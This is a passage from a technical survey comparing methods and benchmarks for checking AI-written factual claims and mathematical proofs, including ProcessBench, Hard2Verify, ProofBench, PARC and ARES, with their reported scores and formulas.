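The scores for identical texts range from 33% to 61.5%, so a score means little unless the method is described. These biographies have no human labels, so the comparison can't show which score is most accurate. Some of the increase is probably real. When Wanner and colleagues compared short claims with their rewritten versions, about 16% of verdicts changed from false to true, and in nearly half of those cases the rewriting had replaced a pronoun. But repeated context can also inflate a score, for instance if several sentences each produce the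 claim that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

The usual argument for splitting sentences into claims is that a verifier judges small claims more accurately. *MiniCheck* (2024) tests this on ten collections of sentences, mostly written by models, each paired with a document and a human label. A split sentence passed only if the document supported every claim in it. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate and the detection rate, so guessing scores 50%.

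GPT-4 scored 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% on sentences split into separate claims, but splitting raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212. Sentences typically contained two to four claims, so splitting them required correspondingly more judgements. It raised some smaller verifiers' scores by about one point and lowered others by up to 3.3 points. Rewriting the sentences to restore context left GPT-4's score at 75.3%, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences in the collections where it applied. The documents were already about the right subject, so GPT-4 could usually infer what a pronoun referred to.

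Splitting a sentence into separate claims might have helped catch an error in a summary of a television interview. One sentence in the summary reported that some airlines say they can't control the weather or labor problems, and that experts reject this. The expert in the interview agreed about the weather and disagreed only about labor. One of the sentence's four claims is therefore false, and a verifier that reads the sentence as a whole may overlook it.

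False alarms may have offset this gain. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 14% of true sentences that contain three claims. Long proofs are hard to accept for the same reason. Splitting also shows which part of a sentence is wrong and can help a search engine find evidence. The MiniCheck researchers also trained a small verifier on invented examples that required it to check several facts at once. It scored 74.7% on whole sentences, close to GPT-4's score, at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

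### Sharing evidence between claims

A judge that checks only one claim may also miss evidence found in a search for another. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking claims and passages in a single probability model. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each passage from a reliable source starts with a 99% chance. A language model then estimates whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and with what probability.

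In their example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which makes the claim about 31% likely. Allowing for the 1% chance that a passage is wrong raises this to 32%. If a third passage contradicts the second, the second gets less weight and the claim's probability rises to 59%, even though the third passage doesn't mention the claim.

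Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 of Min and colleagues' labelled biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, as the judge:

| Method | F1 | Average error in a biography's score |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's prompt | 0.64 | 27 points |
| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 16 points |
| Each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 23 points |
| Each claim with every passage | 0.83 | 11 points |
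| The same, with passages also compared with one another | 0.83 | 11 points |

The improvement came entirely from checking every claim against every passage. Comparing passages with each other added nothing, because most related passages agreed. On four other datasets, which had no human labels, the method found about as many supported claims as competing methods did, so there is no clear evidence of a gain outside biographies.

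It also takes a lot of computation. A biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim could need nearly 2,900 comparisons between claims and passages, plus about 8,600 between passages, while FActScore's prompt needs 31 judgements. Removing duplicate passages reduces the number of comparisons.

In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) use the same network to repair texts. Their program gives a language model the false claims and all the passages linked to them, and repeats this until the score is high enough or stops improving. In one example, an answer's score rises from 42% to 93%. Neither method links one claim to another, so a text whose claims are each true gets a perfect score regardless of how they fit together.

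### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from texts that arrange true statements misleadingly. One example has three events: Mike hit Amy, Mike and Amy broke up, and Amy went to the movies with John. A misleading version puts the trip to the movies first, which suggests that it provoked the violence. FActScore would give this version 100% because every statement is still true.

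The test uses 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, each paired with its source. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text from it one event at a time, under the instruction that each event happened after the ones before. For a list of $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

$$D=\frac{\text{number of pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

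The misleading story about Amy reverses two of its three pairs, so $D$ is 67%. Each summary had four misleading versions, from an easy one with 80–90% of its pairs reversed to an extreme one with 5–15% reversed. Two people checked 200 of the misleading texts and found that, at every level, the meaning had changed in at least 96% and the events themselves were intact in at least 98%.

The results are given as AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC-ROC is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

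| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, claims and order | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, because it gave nearly all the texts high scores. The same model did better when it read the whole text, but it averaged only 64.2%, which was the best result of any existing evaluator.

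Whole-text reading improved with model size, from 50.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 63.5% for the largest. The tests covered only GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. A stronger model would help much less with claim-by-claim checking, because a verifier given only "Mike hit Amy" has no information about when the hit happened relative to the other events.

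Zheng and colleagues therefore added a check on order, which they call DoveScore. It separates descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", from events. $S_D$ and $S_E$ are the shares of each kind that the source supports, $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the degree of shuffling among the supported events, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

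The misleading story about Amy contains only events, all of them true, so $\alpha$ and $S_E$ are both 1. Two of the three pairs are reversed, so $S_{EO}$ is 1/3 and the story scores 33%.

DoveScore's average is 14.8 points higher than FActScore's with the same underlying model, but only one point higher than the same model's average when it reads the whole text. On the extreme texts, DoveScore does slightly worse than the whole-text reading. Checking the order of events therefore recovered roughly what was lost by splitting the text. The order check also requires working out the true sequence of events in both texts, which is difficult when a story uses flashbacks. Its formula penalises every reversed pair of events equally, whether or not the order matters to the story.

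A model wrote the misleading texts by following a set procedure, so they may differ from what a human propagandist would write. Min and colleagues had themselves warned that FActScore may not suit human writing that contains deliberate or implicit deception.

### Which dependencies change the verdict

Many dependencies between facts are mild. For example, a claim about "she" or "that year" depends on an earlier sentence, but naming the person or year usually makes it independent.

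A claim can also depend on an earlier error. If InstructGPT, ChatGPT or PerplexityAI wrote that Ylona Garcia appeared in a certain television show, and Wikipedia didn't support this, Min and colleagues' annotators marked the accompanying claim that it was a TV show as irrelevant. They gave this label to about 14% of InstructGPT's claims and 10% of ChatGPT's, nearly always because the claims depended on something unsupported. The published scores count such claims as failures, and leaving them out would raise InstructGPT's score from 42.5% to about 49%. Deciding whether to count them resembles deciding how to treat inherited errors in a chain, but it affects only how much the claim counts, because the show is a TV show whether or not Garcia appeared in it.

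Order, cause and implication change the verdict because these connections are part of the text's meaning. A checker can state the order of two events as a separate claim, such as "Mike hit Amy before she went to the movies with John", and look it up. A story with 20 events has 190 such pairs, though most of them won't matter. Cause is harder to check, since a source can confirm both events and their order without showing whether one led to the other.

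Implication is the hardest of the three when the conclusion isn't on record. PerplexityAI wrote that William Waldegrave was a grandson of King James II. According to Wikipedia, his father's title was created for an earlier Waldegrave, who was the king's grandson. The system apparently combined the two relationships. A fact-checker doesn't need to reconstruct this mistake, because Waldegrave's family is on record. If no source listed his grandparents, the checker would need both relationships to examine the inference itself.

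## Benchmarks of AI models that look for the faulty step

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well AI models judge reasoning. These benchmarks are collections of solutions in which experts have marked the errors. In the most common test, a model reads a solution and either identifies the first faulty step or reports that there isn't one. Researchers then compare its answers with the experts' labels.

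### Two kinds of verifier

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. A step fails if its score is below a chosen threshold. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or to reward a model during training for sound steps as well as right answers.

Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model on labels from people, which are expensive. Math-Shepherd, a later process reward model, was trained instead on estimates of how likely a solver was to reach the right answer from each step. Zheng and colleagues, who built the ProcessBench benchmark, point out that these estimates depend on which model continues the solution. They also point out that a faulty step can get a high estimate, because models often reach right answers through faulty steps.

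The alternative is a critic, a general language model prompted to review the solution in writing and then give a verdict. Writing a review lets the model test a doubtful step. One problem in ProcessBench is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then used the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which gives 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The critic QwQ-32B-Preview tried the rule on 30°, found that the cosines of 30° and 150° have opposite signs, and correctly identified the use of this rule as the first error.

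### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which appeared in December 2024, contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and only had to find errors, not solve the problems. They still hesitated when they weren't sure what a correct solution looked like, which made labeling slower and less reliable, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

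Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in one or two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark omits many of the cases experts found hardest. Among the solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the error-free ones but only 48% of the faulty ones. Experts can disagree about a faulty solution in more ways, because to agree they must all name the same step.

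The score combines two rates. Let $a$ be the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right first step. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that never reports an error has $a=100\%$ and $b=0$. The ordinary average of these rates is 50%, but the harmonic mean is 0, so a verifier can't score well by approving everything. Pandit and colleagues call this measure balanced F1 to distinguish it from the usual F1, which the fact-checking studies use. For tasks that don't involve naming a step, $b$ is the detection rate.

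The table shows the balanced F1 of three verifiers on ProcessBench and how often a solution with the right final answer contained a faulty step.

| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Skywork-PRM-7B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 70.8 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 53.6 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 22.9 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
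| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 21.0 | 53.5 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, about half of the right answers came with faulty reasoning. Skywork-PRM-7B was the best process reward model not trained by Zheng and colleagues, but its score fell sharply as the problems got harder. The score of the critic o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, fell much less. Zheng and colleagues trained their own process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. It averaged 56.5 across the four collections, compared with 42.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd.

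### Hard2Verify

A later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025. The published percentages for this model can't come from the full set of solutions, so they probably cover only part of it. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model acting as a critic, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

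Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote its 200 solutions, which have 1,860 steps in total. Nearly four fifths of the solutions are for open-ended questions, where a verifier can't simply recall a final answer. The 52 annotators spent more than 500 hours on the solutions, each of which went through one round of marking and three of review.

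The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect, counting any step that depends on an error as incorrect. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. All three models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The weak ones passed nearly every step, whether or not it was correct. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, also approved faulty steps. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 had split a proof into cases and left one out. The missing case resembles the missing evidence in Ought's film-review experiment.

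### Finding that a solution is wrong and finding where

Pandit and colleagues found that locating an error is harder than detecting one. GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 when judging whole solutions, but 69.7 when asked to identify the first error. Its score rose to 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points this way, but several weaker models lost points.

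The table converts the percentages for this second method into numbers of solutions. Each row uses one set of step labels, so the difference between the last two columns doesn't come from a change of instructions.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Faulty solutions rejected (of 158) | First faulty step identified (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
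| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

In 41 of the 148 faulty solutions that GPT-5 rejected, the first step it rejected was not the first faulty one. It had either rejected a sound step or missed the first error and found a later one.

Pandit and colleagues treat a score of 50 as random guessing. That baseline suits a yes-or-no question but is too high for locating the first error, because the solutions average about nine steps and a verifier that picked one at random would rarely be right. A score of 40 on the location task can therefore reflect some ability.

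Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested how well newer models verify 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts kept checking each proof past the first error, because a harmless slip in notation may appear long before a serious mistake. They classed errors as fatal if they invalidated the argument and recoverable if a small correction would fix them. Another model then compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis, and human reviewers agreed with this model's judgements 96.7% of the time.

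| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the rest were nearly always sound. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 when reasons were taken into account, at 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.9.

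These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model gave conflicting verdicts when it checked them repeatedly. The results also date from mid-2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

### Strictness

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ in strictness as well as skill. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and found that it had been too strict in 94 of them, treating customary omissions, equivalent wordings and trivial choices of notation as real errors. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, mostly because it missed unjustified steps or incomplete arguments.

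The wording of a prompt can considerably change how strictly a model judges proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-30B with different prompts on 204 proofs, few of which were correct. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt designed for olympiad proofs, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct. Differences between two verifiers' results may therefore be partly due to their prompts.

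Further training can have a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded the same model for matching human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs, and its ordinary F1 on the 204 proofs rose from 37 to 69. They then tested it on problems with known final answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before training, 60% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, and afterwards 63% did, a difference within the noise. But it accepted only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. Some of the solutions it rejected may have had faulty reasoning, but the pattern suggests that the model had become stricter without getting much better at mathematics.

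A verifier may start out lenient because approving a proof takes less work than rejecting it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found that early in training, their models' approvals were much shorter than their rejections, which had to explain a flaw. A common training method gives each response equal total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. This reinforced the short approvals. Weighting all words equally instead encouraged long, repetitive reviews. Yang and colleagues combined the two weightings and gave no reward to rambling or repetitive reviews. Their largest model's accuracy on 238 proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

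Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed a verifier's strictness without any training. They noticed that the verifier's review of a step often only justified a verdict it seemed to have already reached. In one solution, someone has x − 16 + 100 bandages and uses 25. The solution gives the remainder as x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier repeated the wrong figure without doing the subtraction.

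They suspected that the verifier's internal activity just before it began the paragraph about a step already contained a tendency to accept or reject that step. To test this, they recorded the activity at the paragraph break before the verifier rejected a faulty step and before it accepted one. The difference between the two averages gave a "strict" direction. Adding this direction at each paragraph break made the verifier reject more steps, and in the bandage problem the verifier did the arithmetic and found the error. A "lenient" direction had the opposite effect.

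Applying either direction to every solution reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a simple test that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a solution is correct, and used the prediction to choose the direction. With Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify, this beat taking a vote among several reviews by 2.2 points and used a seventh of the computation. The researchers could improve the score only by treating likely correct and likely faulty solutions differently, which requires some information about correctness as well as a stricter or more lenient standard.

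### Longer thinking and repeated votes

Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of spending more computation on the same verifier. Letting it reason for longer before giving its verdicts raised the balanced F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. Taking a majority vote among 4 to 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Checking may be a sequential task, so one careful reading may be worth more than many hurried ones. Majority voting may not help, because it makes the verifier more consistent, including in missing the errors it usually misses. If a quick review catches a particular bad step 60% of the time, a majority of 15 independent reviews would catch it about 79% of the time. But if a quick review catches the step only 40% of the time, the majority would catch it about 21% of the time.

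A different rule, requiring every review to accept the proof, suits errors that only a few reviews catch. Kong and colleagues applied this rule to eight runs of a verifier they had trained. On 94 test proofs, the detection rate rose from 77% to 85%, while the acceptance rate for valid proofs fell only from 81% to 79%. If every valid proof had an independent 81% chance of passing each run, the acceptance rate would have fallen to about 19%. The runs clearly tended to agree about each proof, which kept false alarms low but also limited how many more errors they could catch.

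### Whether checking costs as much as solving

Plans to have weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems depend on checking being easier than solving. The time annotators spent in Pandit and colleagues' study suggests that checking still takes considerable effort. On average, they took 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review another annotator's grading, and the longest solution took up to four hours. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. The comparison is loose because few contestants solve every problem, and the annotators had official solutions, the internet and mathematical software but also had to label every step.

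Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. They compared the share of steps the model got right (its solve rate) with the share on which its verdict matched the annotators' (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on nearly every problem, which they take as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as capable as the solver.

This comparison proves very little. Let $s$ be the solve rate, $a$ the acceptance rate for correct steps and $b$ the detection rate for incorrect ones. Then

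$$\text{verification rate}=s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

A verifier that accepts every step has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so its verification rate equals the solve rate even though it checks nothing. A verifier does better than this if the bad steps it catches even slightly outnumber the good steps it rejects. Across the whole benchmark, 58% of the steps are correct, so Llama 3.3 70B would agree with the annotators on about 61% of the steps despite missing nine tenths of the errors.

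A better comparison uses whole solutions. GPT-5 identified the first faulty step in 107 of the 158 faulty solutions, or 68%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote 128 solutions, of which 38, or 30%, were flawless. On this measure, finding the error was easier than writing a correct proof. But the two tasks are hard to compare fairly, because a verifier choosing among about nine steps can sometimes guess right, and many of the faulty solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch.

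Models that are better at solving problems also seem to be better at catching errors. Pandit and colleagues observed that their ranking of verifiers roughly followed the models' mathematical strength. Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 doctoral-level problems. They ranked 11 models, including GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort, by how well they wrote proofs and by how well they judged them, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

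| Measure of checking | Rank correlation with proof writing |
|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected with sound reasons | 0.78 |
| Valid proofs accepted | −0.49 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.21 |

Models that were better at writing proofs caught more errors but also rejected more valid proofs, so balanced F1, the overall score, was only weakly related to proving ability. GLM-5.2 had the highest balanced F1, 68.1, although it wrote acceptable proofs 36% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5.5. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 11 entries. An automatic verifier graded the models' proofs.

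A model that solves problems well can still miss errors it would not make itself. GPT-5.5 rarely left its own proofs incomplete, but a fifth of the flawed proofs it wrongly accepted were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. A model can also be poor at judging its own work. Hard2Verify includes solutions from three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of either other model.

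### What reference solutions and marking schemes add

A grader with a reference solution doesn't have to work out the proof, and a marking scheme also shows which steps matter most. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where the task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of three later stages. A proof that stops after the first of those three stages can earn at most three points out of seven.

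Ma and colleagues' dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions, and five experts used the schemes to grade the proofs from 0 to 7. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues then asked models to grade the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives the average difference from the experts' grades, in points.

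| Material given to the grader | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Without either, o3 overscored the worst proofs by an average of 1.7 points. It apparently failed to measure how much progress an attempt had made towards a proof.

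Part of the improvement may come from using the experts' criteria rather than finding more errors. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different marking scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. Even with the help, the grader sometimes gave credit to proofs that followed the scheme's structure but had false central claims, or treated a fatal error as a small gap.

The best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both kinds of help and takes the median grade, for an average error of 0.93 points. In a separate test, it picked what it judged to be the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a judge that only marks proofs correct or incorrect. Perfect picks would have averaged 4.62. The simpler judge can't rank several flawed proofs, so much of ProofGrader's gain may come from picking better incomplete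 attempts.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that marking schemes and reference proofs did not significantly improve models' judgments of whether a proof was correct. They counted a ProofBench grade of 6 or 7 as correct and anything lower as incorrect, so the exact grade of an incorrect proof did not matter. The two results are compatible if a marking scheme mainly helps a grader decide how many points to deduct for an error.

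Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, matching the errors to particular deductions in the marking schemes. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for agreement by chance, and which counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. The two experts' kappa was 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without help, and none of the 14 models reached 0.70 by ordinary grading or voting, even with a reference solution and marking scheme.

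Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the additional material because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which grade was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which don't exist for a new theorem.

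### Judging steps one at a time

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether models should check a proof step by step. Guo and colleagues had a model judge each step in a separate request and rejected the solution if any step failed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised the F1 score for finding faulty solutions from 75.9 to 83.4. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a similar method lowered accuracy. The proofs accepted under this method were more likely to be correct, but the model rejected too many correct ones.

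Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different measures. Both rejected a solution if a single step failed, which makes a verifier stricter. Guo and colleagues reported F1, which tends to rise with strictness when most solutions are faulty. Among their problems with final answers, 60% of solutions were faulty, so a verifier that rejected everything would score about 75. Some of their gain may therefore come from rejecting more solutions, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls with every valid proof the verifier rejects.

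Neither experiment tests factored evaluation, because Guo and colleagues showed the model all the other steps each time, and Mahdavi and colleagues showed it the proof with one step highlighted. Asking for a verdict on each step can also help when one model reads the whole solution once, as it did for GPT-5 on Hard2Verify.

### High scores and unreliable verdicts

A verifier can score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of proofs graded by people. They wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, accepts any other proof that contains a row of three dashes, and rejects the rest. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate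 sections. A small classifier that also had no real understanding of the proofs was right 75% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

Even a skilled verifier's acceptances become unreliable when correct proofs are rare. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 86% of the correct solutions and 6% of the faulty ones. At those rates, if half of a collection of proofs were correct, 93% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If only one proof in 100 were correct, 12% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

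Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 attempts by a weaker model, gpt-oss-120B, at two hard USAMO problems. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

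## Experiments with methods that track which step rests on which

The verifiers in these benchmarks mostly read solutions as plain text and had to infer which steps depended on which. Other experiments make the dependencies explicit before a verifier judges any step. A program can then use the dependency graph to choose which earlier steps to show the verifier and, once the verifier has found an error, which later steps to reject.

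### Showing a verifier only the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method PARC, for Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises.
2. A model checks the step alone for miscalculations, and then beside its premises for faulty logic.
3. A program goes through the graph and marks a step as an inherited error if it passed both checks but has a faulty premise.

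The last stage needs no judgement. In the fraction problem with the miscopied 3/5, the program would mark x = 5 as an inherited error once a model had rejected the step before it.

PARC is closer to factored evaluation than the step-by-step checks by Guo and colleagues and by Mahdavi and colleagues, because its verifier isn't given the rest of the solution. The verifier therefore relies heavily on the list of premises. An unnecessary premise only gives it more to read, but a missing one can make a correct step impossible to verify.

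Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises, depending on the set of problems, and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% to 73%. Usually, between a fifth and a third of the premises the two larger models listed were unnecessary. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, which took many more queries and made the lists less precise, because the models tended to include premises of premises.

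The researchers tested the method on 607 solutions to school and competition problems, about two thirds of them faulty. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and GPT-4o planted errors in some of the correct ones and adjusted the later steps to match. Another model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels. About half of the faulty steps were inherited errors.

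The table shows the percentage of steps that verifiers labelled correctly on two of the four sets of problems.

| Verifier | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

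Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the improvement as 6 to 16 percentage points, but across all models and problems, the change ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 17.5.

The largest improvement was on inherited errors. For the GSM8K solutions that were wrong without any planted error, the percentages of correct labels were:

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
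|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97 | 89 | 96 | 94 |
| Native error | 61 | 75 | 48 | 55 |
| Inherited error | 12 | 58 | 13 | 45 |

Models that read all the earlier steps had to identify inherited errors themselves and rarely did. PARC labels these errors automatically, and much of its advantage comes from that labelling. The smaller gain on native errors is better evidence that removing irrelevant text helps a verifier, though PARC's use of separate questions for calculation and logic might also contribute to that gain.

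PARC also made the verifiers more likely to reject correct reasoning. On fully correct solutions from one set of problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 90%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell from 91% to 51%. The graph can make these false alarms worse. If a verifier wrongly rejects an early step, the program also marks every step that depends on it as an inherited error, and those steps can make up most of the solution.

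### Discounting steps that may be wrong

PARC treats every premise as either right or wrong, although verifiers are often unsure. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), the method of You and colleagues, carries this doubt forward. It judges each step only on claims that have survived earlier checks, and a doubtful claim survives in some runs but not in others. One run goes as follows:

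1. The program includes each given claim with a chosen probability, usually close to 1.
2. A language model rates how likely the first step is to follow from the included claims.
3. The program keeps the step as a premise with a probability equal to that rating, and otherwise drops it.
4. The program repeats this for each later step, using whichever claims it has kept.

A step's score is its average rating over many runs. Suppose that the model rates step A at 0.8, and rates step B at 0.9 if A is among the premises and at 0.1 if A is missing. Then A is among the premises in 80% of runs, and B's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If step C follows with certainty from B and can't follow without it, C also scores 0.74, so uncertainty about A lowers C's score even though the inference from B to C is certain.

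In general, let there be $n$ given claims, and let $\alpha$ be a list of 1s and 0s that records which claims before the $k$-th step the program kept. $C(\alpha)$ stands for the kept claims, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the model's rating. The score of the $k$-th step is

$$\tau_k=\sum_{\alpha}\Pr[\alpha]\;\mathcal{E}\bigl(C(\alpha),\,C_{n+k}\bigr)$$

If the program includes given claim $i$ with probability $p_i$, the probability of a particular selection of given claims is

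$$\Pr[\alpha_{1:n}]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}$$

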